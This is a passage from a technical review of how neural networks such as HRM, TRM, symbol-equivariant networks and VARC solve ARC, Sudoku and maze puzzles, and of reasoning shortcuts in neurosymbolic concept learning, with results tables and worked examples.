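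Tests on 9×9 grids provide better evidence about HRM, because the positions, digits and boxes are the same as in training. HRM sometimes fails to fill a single empty cell, and its answers change when the digits are relabelled, so it doesn't apply the Sudoku rule consistently. Ren and Liu found that this was partly because HRM was trained only on very hard puzzles. When they added an easier copy of each puzzle to the training data, with some of the empty cells filled in, the failures on nearly complete grids disappeared. The network's internal states also followed almost the same path on different puzzles with the same cells missing, which Ren and Liu take as a sign of more general rules. They didn't run these tests on TRM, which may behave differently.

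### When the network receives the layout

An earlier experiment gave the network a list of which cells constrain one another. Nandwani, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Models for Output-Space Invariance in Combinatorial Problems*, used a graph neural network with one node for every pairing of a cell and a digit. Each node stands for a statement such as "this cell contains a 3", and all nodes share the same weights, much as the sheets do. Links connect nodes for the same digit in cells that share a row, column or box. The network therefore doesn't have to work out where the boxes are, but it still has to learn what the links mean.

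After training on 10,000 9×9 puzzles, the symbol-equivariant network solved 99.13% of new 9×9 puzzles and 99.63% of 12×12 puzzles, whose boxes aren't square. On 16×16 puzzles, the average fell to 27.31%, with large differences between three training runs. The same design did well at graph colouring, which has no grid and requires neighbouring points to have different colours. After training with four colours, it solved 94.35% of problems that required seven.

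These results suggest that a network with interchangeable symbols can learn the rule "linked cells must differ" in a way that transfers to new symbols. They also suggest that much of the difficulty of a new Sudoku size comes from its layout. The comparison with Freinschlag and colleagues' network is rough because the puzzles and network designs differ, and Nandwani and colleagues used ten times as many original training puzzles.

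Nandwani and colleagues also trained a second network to handle new symbols without a separate node for every digit in every cell. They gave it 16 symbol vectors and, for each 9×9 training puzzle, picked nine at random to stand for the digits, so all 16 got some training. This network solved 88.30% of the 12×12 puzzles and 19.70% of the 16×16 ones. A network with a vector for each symbol can therefore sometimes handle additional symbols if training prepares it for them.

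### What the network can do on larger grids

On 16×16 grids, the symbol-equivariant network filled 51.95% of the empty cells correctly. Picking digits at random would get 6.25%, but a stronger baseline is to pick at random among the digits not yet visible in a cell's row, column or box. That would be right roughly a fifth of the time on grids like those that Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026) made with the same puzzle generator in *G-RRM*, where about 63% of the cells are empty. The network still does much better than that, so it has learned something useful about larger grids. But solving one of them requires filling all of its roughly 160 empty cells correctly.

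Bertram and colleagues trained the network further on 100 puzzles at each larger size. It then solved 22.0% of new 16×16 puzzles and 51.1% of new 25×25 ones. The 25×25 puzzles were probably easier because only half of their cells were empty. A conventional solver completed 92.2% of them without running into a contradiction. A hundred examples are very few for learning Sudoku from scratch, so much of what the network learned on 9×9 grids must carry over. But we can't tell how much of this transfer is due to symmetry without the same experiment on TRM.

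Even on 9×9 grids, the network has no step that checks its answer, so it can output a row with two 3s. Bertram and colleagues therefore use its answers as suggestions for conventional solvers, which do check the rules. In one experiment, a simple search program tried the network's preferred digits first. When the network's whole answer was right, the program's median time fell from 18.2 to 0.6 milliseconds, not counting the network's own running time. The program was not significantly faster when the answer was wrong, because the network usually favoured one digit strongly whether or not that digit was correct.

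### Letting one colour become special

Sudoku never requires a solver to treat 3 differently from 7, but an ARC puzzle may require it to treat red differently from blue. If the network had to treat the two colors alike, it could not learn a rule such as "keep the red one".

Like TRM, the symbol-equivariant network learns a task embedding for each puzzle, but its embedding has a separate part for each colour. The network adds each part to every cell of that colour's sheet. Freinschlag and colleagues start all the parts at the same value, so the network treats all colours alike at first. Training can then make the parts differ.

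In the made-up puzzle from the first section, training can change red's part so that the network keeps whatever is on the red sheet. If we recolour the whole puzzle before training, another colour's part changes instead, so the learner is still symmetric.

Orange and grey don't appear in the demonstrations, so their parts stay equal and the network treats the two colours alike, as a symmetric learner must. TRM can treat them differently because its vectors for orange and grey differ from the start.

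This design lets the network break the symmetry and does little to discourage it. In CompressARC, the loss increases when the network singles out a colour. The closest equivalent here is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks learned numbers slightly at every training step. It pulls all the parts towards zero and therefore towards one another, which might discourage rules about particular colours. But the network could still learn "keep the red one" when the designer meant "keep the largest". Freinschlag and colleagues measured accuracy on ARC, not which of several possible rules the network had learned.

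### Fewer copies, about the same score

The network trained on the same ARC puzzles as HRM and TRM, 960 for ARC-AGI-1 and 1,280 for ARC-AGI-2. The network doesn't need recoloured copies of the puzzles, so Freinschlag and colleagues used only the eight turns and flips. The table gives scores with two attempts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Network | Copies of each puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
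|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | about 1,000 | 40.3% (35.6–45.1) | 5.0% (2.3–10.5) |
| TRM | about 1,000 | 44.6% (39.7–49.4) | 7.8% (4.0–13.6) |
| Symbol-equivariant network | 8 | 45.3% (40.4–50.2) | 7.1% (3.4–12.6) |

TRM and the symbol-equivariant network differ by about three puzzles out of 400 on ARC-AGI-1 and by less than one out of 120 on ARC-AGI-2, so neither is clearly more accurate. Symmetry lets the symbol-equivariant network reach this score with less than a hundredth as many copies as TRM.

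Fewer copies also mean fewer task embeddings, each of which has 256 numbers per colour. If every copy has its own embedding, as in TRM, the ARC-AGI-1 training set needs about 20 million numbers, compared with TRM's 490 million. Those 20 million are still ten times the network's 2 million weights.

But TRM may not need 1,000 copies either. ARC Prize found that HRM came within 4% of its best score with 30. We would need TRM's score with eight copies to measure how much symmetry reduces the number needed.

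The 13-point lead over a version of TRM with matched settings, which scored 32.3% on ARC-AGI-1, is weak evidence of a larger gain in accuracy because those settings don't suit TRM. Random stopping alone reduced its score from 44.6% to 34.8%, and two-dimensional positions alone reduced it to 38.4%. The 13 points also include the effect of the sheets and the extra attention layers. When Freinschlag and colleagues removed only the shared vector on Sudoku, the effect was only four points. They don't report that test for ARC.

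### Mazes, where symmetry is wrong

In the maze task, walls, open cells and start points each have their own role, which is the same in every maze. When Freinschlag and colleagues made all the symbols share one vector, as the digits do in Sudoku, the network solved none of the 1,000 test mazes. Its input showed which cells had the same symbol, but not which symbol meant "wall". The network didn't work this out from the arrangement of the cells, although that is possible in principle.

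With a separate vector for each symbol, the same design solved 88.8%, compared with 85.3% for TRM and 74.5% for HRM. This network was no longer symmetric, so symmetry can't explain its lead over TRM. Freinschlag and colleagues suggest that the larger representation or the additional attention layer might explain it. The network's score also depended on position information, falling to 78.3%, below TRM's, when positions were one-dimensional.

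## Vision ARC: reading the rule from a task vector

Position information also matters a great deal to VARC (Vision ARC), the image-based network that Keya Hu and colleagues at MIT introduced in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*. Like TRM, VARC learns a task embedding for each puzzle. Researchers can compare these embeddings with one another and with known rules, so they don't have to judge the rule from the answers alone. This works only if the embedding contains the rule, which it mostly doesn't in the original VARC.

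### A puzzle on a canvas

VARC is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches. It answers in a single pass, with no recurrence. Each input grid goes on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels, divided into 1,024 patches of two by two pixels. The network receives the patches and the puzzle's task embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and predicts the colour of every pixel in the output. It also draws a border along the output's right and bottom edges, which sets the output's size.

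During training, Hu and colleagues scale each grid up by a random whole number and place it at a random position on the canvas. These versions all share one embedding because the rule is assumed not to depend on the grid's position or cell size. Rotated, flipped and recoloured versions have their own embeddings, as in TRM, because these changes can alter the rule. For example, objects that fall downwards in the original puzzle fall sideways after a quarter turn.

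VARC first trains on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, with 1,000 extra examples of each generated by RE-ARC. For a new puzzle, it starts with the resulting weights and a random embedding, then adjusts both through test-time training on the demonstrations. This training uses the original puzzle and 50 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions, and takes about 70 seconds. VARC then predicts the output for 510 versions of the test input and submits the two most common grids. Each puzzle gets its own copy of the network, whereas HRM and TRM train on all the evaluation puzzles together.

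VARC solved 54.5% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Combining it with a U-Net, and repeating the test-time training four times for each model, raised the scores to 60.4% and 11.1%. The average person scores about 60.2% on ARC-AGI-1. Voting across versions of the test input improves VARC's score more than TRM's. With a single attempt, VARC scored 35.9% using one version and 49.8% with voting.

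### What the visual assumptions contribute

Hu and colleagues began with a plain version of the network and added one change at a time.

| Change added to the version above | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Plain version, with cells numbered in one long line | 26.8% |
| Two-dimensional positions | 32.8% |
| Two-dimensional positions relative to other cells | 43.0% |
| Larger canvas, with patches that can cover several cells | 45.4% |
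| Random placement on the canvas | 48.3% |
| Random enlargement | 54.5% |

The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are added. In the finished network, replacing the two-dimensional relative positions with one-dimensional ones lowers the score by only 3.5 points. Random enlargement adds 6.2 points even when it is added last. Hu and colleagues suggest that enlargement helps because nothing in a transformer's design makes it treat large and small shapes alike, while dividing the image into patches already helps with changes in position.

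The network learns scale symmetry from enlarged training examples, much as HRM and TRM learn colour symmetry from recoloured ones. Enlargement also makes some rules harder to state in pixels. "Move one cell to the right" means one pixel at normal size and three at triple size, so the network has to work out the size of a cell from the picture.

The first round of training contributes even more. VARC scored 26.4% without it, 43.1% with 16 training puzzles, 49.6% with 80, and 54.5% with all 400. Sixteen puzzles can't contain many of the rules in the evaluation set, yet they provide more than half of the gain. This suggests that the benefit comes more from general skill with grids, such as copying and recolouring, than from a stock of known rules. The HRM and TRM scores couldn't separate these two explanations.

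The extra examples matter too. When Hu and colleagues trained VARC on the 400 puzzles without them, it scored 31.5%. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck later reached 40.0%, also without the extra examples, by adding transformed copies of the puzzles and using about 20 times as much test-time training.

### An embedding that the network can ignore

Hu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the 400 training puzzles and found that puzzles with neighbouring embeddings often had similar rules. For example, two neighbouring puzzles both require copying a small coloured pattern onto marked cells. During this first round of training, all the puzzles share the same weights, so the network needs the embeddings to tell the puzzles apart.

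Test-time training removes most of this need, because the network has only one puzzle to learn and training can store the rule in any of its 18 million weights. Deliège and colleagues found that the new embeddings often stayed close to their random starting values and differed from the training embeddings in direction and length. Freezing the embedding at random values, or at zero, lowered VARC's accuracy only slightly.

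They therefore split test-time training into two steps. If θ stands for the network's weights, e for the embedding, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the demonstrations, the first step keeps θ fixed and looks for

e* = argmin_e Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ, e))

The embedding e* is the one with which the existing network best reproduces the demonstrations. The second step keeps e* fixed and trains θ. During the first step, the demonstrations can affect the answer only through the embedding, which plays the same role as the puzzle identifiers in TRM. The weights are also still those that gave the training embeddings their meaning, so old and new embeddings can be sensibly compared.

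### Decoding rules that the experimenters know

ARC doesn't come with written rules, so Deliège and colleagues made puzzles with known ones. In their LUCD set, each input is a 10×10 grid with a single coloured cell. Each rule applies up to two of four operations: move left (L), move up (U), grow into a cross (C), or grow in all directions (D). Order doesn't matter and an operation can be repeated, so there are 15 rules, of which one changes nothing, four use one operation, and ten use two.

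They trained VARC on one puzzle for each rule, then fitted a linear probe to the 15 embeddings. For each rule k, the probe computes a score from an embedding e,

s_k = w_k · e + b_k

and picks the rule with the highest score. The numbers w_k and b_k come from fitting the training embeddings. Deliège and colleagues then made 150 new puzzles with the same rules, obtained an embedding for each, and applied the probe.

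They ran a different test on real ARC puzzles, presenting the 400 training puzzles again as if they were new and checking whether each puzzle's original embedding was among the five closest to its new one. They did the same with ConceptARC and also tested whether a probe could identify which of the 16 concepts a puzzle belonged to.

| Test | Chance | Original procedure | Embedding trained alone |
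|---|---|---|---|
| LUCD: the right rule out of 15 | 6.7% | 11.3% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1: original embedding among the five closest | 1.3% | 6.5% | 86.25% |
| ConceptARC: original embedding among the five closest | 3.1% | 69.4% | 98.8% |
| ConceptARC: the right concept out of 16 | 6.2% | 21.3% | 60.6% |

The perfect LUCD score is impressive because the probe had only one example of each rule. New puzzles with the same rule must produce similar embeddings, even though the grids differ. But the comparison with 11.3% is a little unfair to the original procedure, because the probe learned from embeddings made in a different way. When Deliège and colleagues fitted the probe to embeddings from the original procedure, it identified 39.2% of the rules. The original embeddings therefore contain some information about the rule, but in a different form from the training embeddings.

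The retrieval scores are weaker evidence of rule induction. VARC had already trained on these puzzles, so it could return to the original embedding by recognising the puzzle, whether it had learned the intended rule or a shortcut. Deliège and colleagues acknowledge that memory alone might be enough to retrieve the embedding. VARC also retrieved it for 77.1% of the puzzles it failed to solve, compared with 91.2% of those it solved.

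New puzzles avoid this problem, but they have no original embedding to find. Deliège and colleagues looked for the training puzzle closest to each ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzle. The closest pair was the same puzzle, which appears in both sets under different names. Other close pairs had similar rules, such as filling in a missing part of a regular pattern, while distant pairs often had little in common.

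They also matched ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to ConceptARC's concepts. They labeled each of 80 evaluation puzzles by hand with up to three concepts, and the closest ConceptARC puzzle belonged to one of those concepts 36.3% of the time. They put chance at about 6.3%, but a random guess would match one of three concepts out of 16 almost 19% of the time, so the advantage over chance is smaller than they report. Among the quarter of puzzles with the closest matches, agreement was 60%.

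The probe on LUCD also can only output one of 15 rules, all of which VARC was trained on. Each LUCD puzzle has ten demonstrations of a simple change to one cell, so there is little room for a shortcut. The experiment shows that an embedding can identify a familiar rule, but it doesn't test which rule VARC applies when the demonstrations fit several.

Researchers could use this method to test which rule VARC has learned in the made-up puzzle from the first section. They could train an embedding on the three demonstrations and compare it with the embeddings of puzzles that clearly depend on size or clearly depend on colour. They could also compare the embeddings of recoloured copies of the puzzle, which should differ more from one another if VARC has learned the colour rule.

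### How much the embedding can do alone

An embedding that contains the rule is useful only if the network can apply that rule. Deliège and colleagues measured how many new puzzles the network trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved with two attempts. Mini-ARC is another collection of ARC-like puzzles.

| Puzzles | Original procedure | Embedding only | Embedding, then weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 evaluation | 53.8% | 17.2% | 55.2% |
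| ConceptARC | 32.5% | 14.4% | 37.5% |
| Mini-ARC | 62.4% | 34.9% | 71.1% |

Training only a 512-number embedding solved about one in six ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The network could already carry out a suitable rule for these puzzles, and training only had to find the embedding that selected it. Trying eight embeddings for each puzzle and keeping the one that best fitted the demonstrations raised the score to 18.5%. Applying two embeddings one after the other raised it to 20.3%. Most of the other puzzles that VARC can solve require changing its weights.

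The two-step method beats the original procedure by 1.4 points on ARC-AGI-1, or about six puzzles. VARC's score had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points over Hu and colleagues' four runs, so this gain could be chance. The gains on the other two collections are larger. An embedding that reflects the rule therefore makes at most a modest difference to accuracy, which fits the finding that VARC does almost as well with a frozen random embedding.

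A ConceptARC puzzle counts as solved only if all three of its test inputs are right. The two-step method got 57.1% of individual test inputs right and solved 37.5% of the puzzles. That is well above the roughly 19% it would solve if its successes were spread over the inputs at random, but far below the 57.1% it would solve if it always got either all three inputs right or none. On many puzzles, then, VARC either has a rule that works for only some inputs or makes mistakes in applying a good one.

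The network trained on ARC-AGI-1 did surprisingly badly on the simple puzzles with known rules. When Deliège and colleagues trained only the embedding, it solved 67.3% of the LUCD puzzles. On another set, in which a single cell moves a fixed distance, it solved 19.8% this way and all of them once the weights could change too. So a network can solve over half of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without a ready-made way to move one cell four places left and three down.

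### Which moves can the network combine?

Deliège and colleagues used the second set, called Moves, to find out which new rules an embedding can express. The cell moves up to five places left or right and up to five places up or down, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 rules. Each rule is a point on a map, with "three right, two up" at (3, 2) and "no move" at (0, 0).

When VARC trained on all 121 moves, its embeddings formed an almost regular grid that resembled this map. The embedding for "three right, two up" was similar to those for "three right" and "two up". For 94 of the 100 diagonal moves, the two matching straight moves ranked first or second in similarity among the horizontal and vertical moves. But the embedding for "three right, two up" was much less similar to the one for "one right", so the network doesn't seem to represent "three right" as "one right" repeated three times.

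A linear probe could also estimate the distances from the embeddings. When Deliège and colleagues fitted it to embeddings from the first round of training, its typical error was 2.12 cells, compared with 2.94 for the original procedure. Both errors are large on a scale from −5 to 5. When they fitted it to embeddings from the same kind of test-time training, the errors fell to 0.44 and 1.27. The embedding therefore contains the distance quite precisely, but training the embedding again shifts it enough that a probe fitted to the old ones estimates the distance poorly.

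Deliège and colleagues then trained new networks on only some of the moves and tested the others, adjusting only the embedding.

| Moves used in training | Result on the other moves |
|---|---|
| A limited region of the map | Solved inside the region, failed outside it |
| All horizontal and all vertical moves, but no diagonal ones | Failed to combine them |
| 30 moves chosen at random | Less success where a row or column had only one trained move |
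| 33 moves, three in every row and every column | Almost all solved, except "no move" |

Deliège and colleagues counted the trained moves in the new move's row and those in its column, and found that the smaller of the two counts best predicted success. For "three right, two up", the row contains all the moves that go two up, and the column contains all those that go three right. Success rose sharply when the smaller count reached two.

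Their explanation is that a distance has to appear in more than one combination during training before the network learns to treat it separately. If "two up" appears only with "one left", the network can store the pair as a single rule. If "two up" also appears with "four right", it is more efficient to represent "two up" once and use it in both combinations.

This also explains why the network fails when trained only on horizontal and vertical moves. The row for "two up" contains one trained move, (0, 2), and the column for "three right" contains only (3, 0). The network was trained on both distances, but never in combination with movement in the other direction.

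The networks could combine familiar distances but not produce new ones. One network had learned to move a cell one place right and three places right. Deliège and colleagues tried, by hand and with an automatic search, to construct an embedding that would add the two and move the cell four places, but found none. Applying two moves in succession and training both embeddings together didn't work either. A person who understood the moves as numbers would find moving four places no harder than moving three.

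Deliège and colleagues call this interpolation without extrapolation, meaning that the network can fill gaps between the rules it has learned but can't go beyond them. "Recombination" might be a better word for most of the successes, since they combine a horizontal and a vertical distance from training rather than inferring a new distance from those on either side of it. Some solved moves lay further out than the trained moves in the same row or column, but they still used distances from training.

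The limit applies to the embedding and the frozen network together. Deliège and colleagues think the network can't add moves because it was never trained to. Their search doesn't prove that no suitable embedding exists. Updating the weights on ten demonstrations of a new move is enough for the network to solve it.

### New rules in other systems

Another network shows the same gap between familiar and new rules. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, trained a network that computes an initial vector of 256 numbers from the demonstrations. It then improves the vector step by step while the other weights stay fixed, much like the first step of Deliège and colleagues' method. It solved up to 80% of puzzles whose rules had occurred in training with different grids, but at most 15.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Improving the vector doubled the evaluation score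 from 7.75%, so the search helps with new puzzles, but only to a level close to VARC's 17.2%.

Updating all the weights doesn't always overcome the limit. Ouellette (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* by training a small language model from random weights on 14 kinds of puzzle. Each kind used one or two operations that flip, shift or recolour a grid. The model was then tested on seven new kinds built from the same operations, such as shifting the grid to the right and then colouring everything green. Even with test-time training on three demonstrations, it solved only 10% of the test puzzles. A system that searched for a program step by step, and examined the grid after each step, solved 80%. That system's programming language contained suitable basic operations, which it could chain in any order.

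No training puzzle shifted the grid to the left, and the language model solved none of the puzzles that required it. When Ouellette added rotated and flipped copies of the puzzles to the training data, the model solved 90% of the left-shift puzzles. Flipping a puzzle that shifts right produces one that shifts left, so the rule was no longer new to the model. The copies raised the overall score to 36%, but the model still scored zero on puzzles such as rotating the grid by 180 degrees.

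### Information that the network doesn't use

Another experiment by Deliège and colleagues separates what an embedding contains from what the network can do with it. They trained VARC on 49 moves without colour changes and eight colour changes without moves. The new puzzles combined a move with a colour change, such as moving a blue cell two places left and turning it green.

| Test-time training | Puzzles solved | Closest colour change is the right one | Closest move is the right one |
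|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Embedding and weights together | about 99.95% | 13.3% | 40% |

Training only the embedding produced a vector close to both parts of the rule, but the network never generated the correct grid. Deliège and colleagues conclude that the network had found the rule but couldn't execute it. The embedding does contain both parts, but the researchers found them by comparing it with embeddings for known rules, and the network couldn't use the embedding that way.

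With the original procedure, the network solved almost every puzzle, but its embedding identified the colour change only about as often as chance (12.5%), so the rule must have been in the weights. The original VARC also solves the LUCD puzzles, so the 11.3% on LUCD doesn't mean that it fails to learn the rules.

Researchers have found both kinds of mismatch between what a probe can read and what affects the answer in a single network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in an image. In its last layers, a probe could read the total from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' contents with contents from an image with a different total didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but the same replacement changed the answer.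 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use.

Deliège and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem than most probing. When VARC solves a new puzzle with its weights frozen, it must be using something in the embedding, because nothing else depends on the demonstrations. But the probe doesn't show that VARC uses the same features as the probe. One way to check would be to edit an embedding so that the probe decodes "right" instead of "left", leave everything else in it unchanged, and see whether VARC moves the cell the other way. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of this type on language models, in which researchers removed the information a probe had found. The probe's performance was a poor predictor of how much the removal affected the model.

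Chance is also too weak a baseline for a probe's score, because a probe may identify a puzzle without inferring its rule. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, used general-purpose image networks with no training on ARC. They represented each demonstration by the difference between the network's vectors for the output and the input, and used that difference to identify which of 794 puzzles the demonstration came from. The best network was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 0.13% for chance. But the same method was right 43.9% of the time when applied to raw pixels, and 38.3% of the time with an image network that had random weights. When they recoloured every demonstration at random, the trained networks' accuracy fell to about 76%, so the networks had partly been recognising puzzles by their colours.

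Deliège and colleagues compared their embeddings with chance and with the original procedure, but not with the raw grids. On LUCD, a probe given only the difference between the output and input grids might also do well, because a cell that has grown into a cross looks very different from one that has moved.

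## Wrong concepts that satisfy the right rule

In ARC, the network receives the colour of every cell and has to find the rule. In a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with explicit logic, the designers often supply the correct rule and the network has to learn the concepts. The network turns an image into concepts, such as which digits it shows, and the fixed rule computes the answer from them. Labels for the concepts are expensive to collect and often missing, so a network may have to learn to read digits from pairs of images labelled only with the digits' sum or product.

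A reasoning shortcut is a wrong reading of the concepts that still gives the right answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the problem. A later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If its network confuses the two, the car still stops whenever it should. But an ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency, so with the same network it would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

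### Flipping both bits

Suppose each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the label for a pair is their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every label right, because

(1 − a) XOR (1 − b) = a XOR b

When pairs of 0s and 1s are labeled only by whether the digits match, a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still labels all four possible pairs correctly, so more such data can't expose the error. If the label were the sum, the network would give 2 for a pair of 0s and be wrong.

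Marconato and colleagues describe a test for systems in which one network classifies each image separately. A rule passes if no two digits give the same label when each is paired with itself. Sums and products of the digits 0 to 9 pass, but XOR fails because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. If a rule passes, a network that gets nearly all the labels right on enough randomly chosen pairs must also classify nearly all the digits correctly.

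With very few training pairs, a network can misread the digits and still get even their sums right. Suppose the only pairs are 4 and 5, with sum 9, and 3 and 2, with sum 5. A network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and both sums would still be right. Adding the pairs 5 and 5, with sum 10, and 5 and 3, with sum 8, leaves only the correct reading.

### How a zero hides the other digit

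Any digit times 0 is 0, so a network can misread 7 and 0 as 2 and 0 and still predict the correct product. Unlike the XOR flip, this error can't be consistent, because a network that always read 7 as 2 would get 7 × 1 wrong.

The training objective also does little to correct such an error. The network gives each possible digit a probability, and training increases the total probability of the digit pairs that produce the right label. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities it gives to the first and second digits being 0, then

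P(product is 0) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

When p₁ is 0.99, this is at least 0.99 whatever p₂ is, so changing how the network reads the second image would barely reduce the training loss. The formula also doesn't depend on which non-zero digit the network gives the highest probability.

### Symmetries of the rule

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the possible readings as solutions to a set of constraints. They look for permutations of the values that map every solution to a solution. Swapping 0 and 1 is one such permutation for XOR. This symmetry comes from the rule rather than the learner, and here it creates ambiguity.

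In one example, the correct reading of three images is 0, 1, 2. The constraints require each image to be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. Rotating all three values gives 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, which also fit, but swapping only two values always breaks a constraint. Labeling any one image determines the other two.

In another example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The only constraints are that the first and last digits add up to 3 and that the middle two also add up to 3. Eight readings that use each digit once satisfy these constraints, so seven of them are shortcuts, meaning wrong readings that still fit. With r possible values and k shortcuts, identifying the right reading takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Here log₄ 8 is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and two labels are enough.

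*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to reasoning shortcuts, with measures of concept quality and a way to check a task for possible shortcuts. In its experiments, both ordinary networks and neurosymbolic systems were far from learning reliably good concepts. Takemura and colleagues applied their method to eight rsbench tasks. They found exactly one shortcut for XOR and at least 10,000, the most their program would count, for each of two driving tasks.

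Their definition of symmetry applies one permutation to one set of values shared by all the concepts. This suits digits, but not objects with colours, shapes and materials. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) illustrates the problem with CLE4EVR, an rsbench task in which two objects must have the same colour, shape and material. There are two colours, three shapes and two materials, so 12 combinations satisfy the rule. One way to create a shared set is to number the values of each attribute, so that "red", "cube" and "rubber" might all become value 0. A permutation that swaps red and blue must then also swap two shapes and two materials. With this method, 60 of the 66 pairs of solutions appear unrelated by symmetry, and the order of the shapes in a settings file determines which shape stays fixed.

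Xu's correction gives each attribute of each object its own permutation, so that all 12 solutions are related. Xu doesn't claim that Takemura and colleagues' published counts are wrong, since they don't specify how they converted the attributes into shared values.

Even with the correction, symmetry accounts for very little of the ambiguity in the driving tasks. Their rule uses 20 yes-or-no concepts, and 812,250 of the roughly one million combinations lead to the same decision, which is to stop and not turn. The only symmetry flips one concept that doesn't affect any decision, so it pairs each combination with just one other. Confusing a pedestrian with a red light changes two concepts, so this symmetry doesn't cover it.

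### Where trained networks misread digits

Xu also trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, labelled only with their sum or product. For each rule, ten networks each trained on 6,000 random pairs and then read the same 2,000 new pairs, making 20,000 readings. They read both digits correctly about 97% of the time. The table counts the wrong readings that still gave the right label.

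| Rule | Networks | Shortcuts | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | One network reads both digits | 0 | |
| Product | One network reads both digits | 94 | All at product 0 |
| Sum | A separate network for each position | 1 | Sum 9 |
| Product | A separate network for each position | 101 | All at product 0 |
| Product, with 7 in the role of 0 | One network reads both digits | 33 | All at label 7 |

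Xu worked out the symmetries for each label before looking at the networks' errors. Forty-nine labels each come from two or more digit pairs, and for 48 of these, symmetry relates all the pairs. The product 12, for example, comes from (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2). Swapping 2 with 3 in the first position and 6 with 4 in the second turns (2, 6) into (3, 4) and leaves the set of four pairs unchanged.

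Product 0 is the exception. Of the 19 pairs that produce it, ten have 0 as the first digit, while every other first digit appears only once, so a permutation that preserves the set can't move 0. The pairs split into three orbits: (0, 0), the nine pairs with 0 only in the first position, and the nine with 0 only in the second.

All 94 shortcuts in the main experiment occurred at product 0, and none occurred in 34,800 readings at the other 48 labels. Multiplication by zero explains this better than the symmetry theory does. A single misread digit can leave a product of 0 unchanged, whereas at the other 48 labels two errors have to cancel out. The symmetry theory doesn't predict the absence of shortcuts at those labels, because its certificate for them means only that any shortcut would be related to the right reading by symmetry.

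Xu tested this explanation by simulating independent errors at each network's own error rates. Of the simulated errors that preserved the label, 99.9% fell at product 0. The simulation produced 6.2 shortcuts per network, while the actual networks had 9.4, so ordinary misreadings could account for about two thirds of the actual shortcuts. Xu suspects that the weak training signal accounts for the rest. But the excess shows only that the errors weren't independent at these average rates, which could have other causes, such as some images being harder to read than others.

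In the last experiment in the table, Xu renumbered the digits inside the rule so that 7 made every product 7, as 0 normally makes every product 0. All the shortcuts moved to label 7. The original pattern therefore came from the role of zero in multiplication, not from the way people write zeros.

### What is possible and what training selects

Xu separates three influences on reasoning shortcuts. Symmetry determines which wrong readings can replace the right one without breaking the rule. The architecture determines which systematic errors the network can make. A single network that reads both digits and has learned to swap 2 and 7 swaps them in both positions, while two separate networks can make different mistakes. Training determines which of the possible errors occur.

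In the digit experiments with one shared network, the same permutation has to apply to both positions, so it always turns a pair of equal digits into another pair of equal digits. It can't turn (1, 1) into (0, 2), although both add up to 2. Under this stricter definition, symmetry no longer relates all the digit pairs that share a label in thirteen cases: the even sums from 2 to 16, and the products 0, 4, 9, 16 and 36. Twelve of these labels produced no shortcuts in 12,000 readings, and all 94 shortcuts came from product 0.

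Using separate networks made more kinds of systematic error possible, but the results hardly changed. Those twelve labels again produced no shortcuts. In the one shortcut on sums, the networks read 2 and 7 as 7 and 2. An analysis of symmetry can therefore identify where a shortcut might occur, but it doesn't predict how often a trained network will take one.

### Why ARC is different

ARC's outputs contain much more information about the concepts than a single label does. Flipping both of XOR's input bits leaves its label unchanged, so the label can't reveal the flip. Under a rule such as "keep the largest", recolouring the input recolours the output in the same way, so a network that confused red with blue would draw the shape in the wrong colour and fail the demonstration.

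In ARC, the main uncertainty is about the rule. A network can identify every colour and size correctly and still learn the wrong rule, but a new input can expose the mistake. The XOR flip never causes an error on XOR itself, so people can detect it only by checking the concepts or using them for another task.

A network for ARC may also need concepts that nobody labels, such as "object" or "inside", so it can be wrong about both the concepts and the rule. Takemura and colleagues limit their analysis to systems with an explicit rule, so their method can't count the shortcuts available to a network such as TRM or VARC.

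### Concept labels and additional tasks

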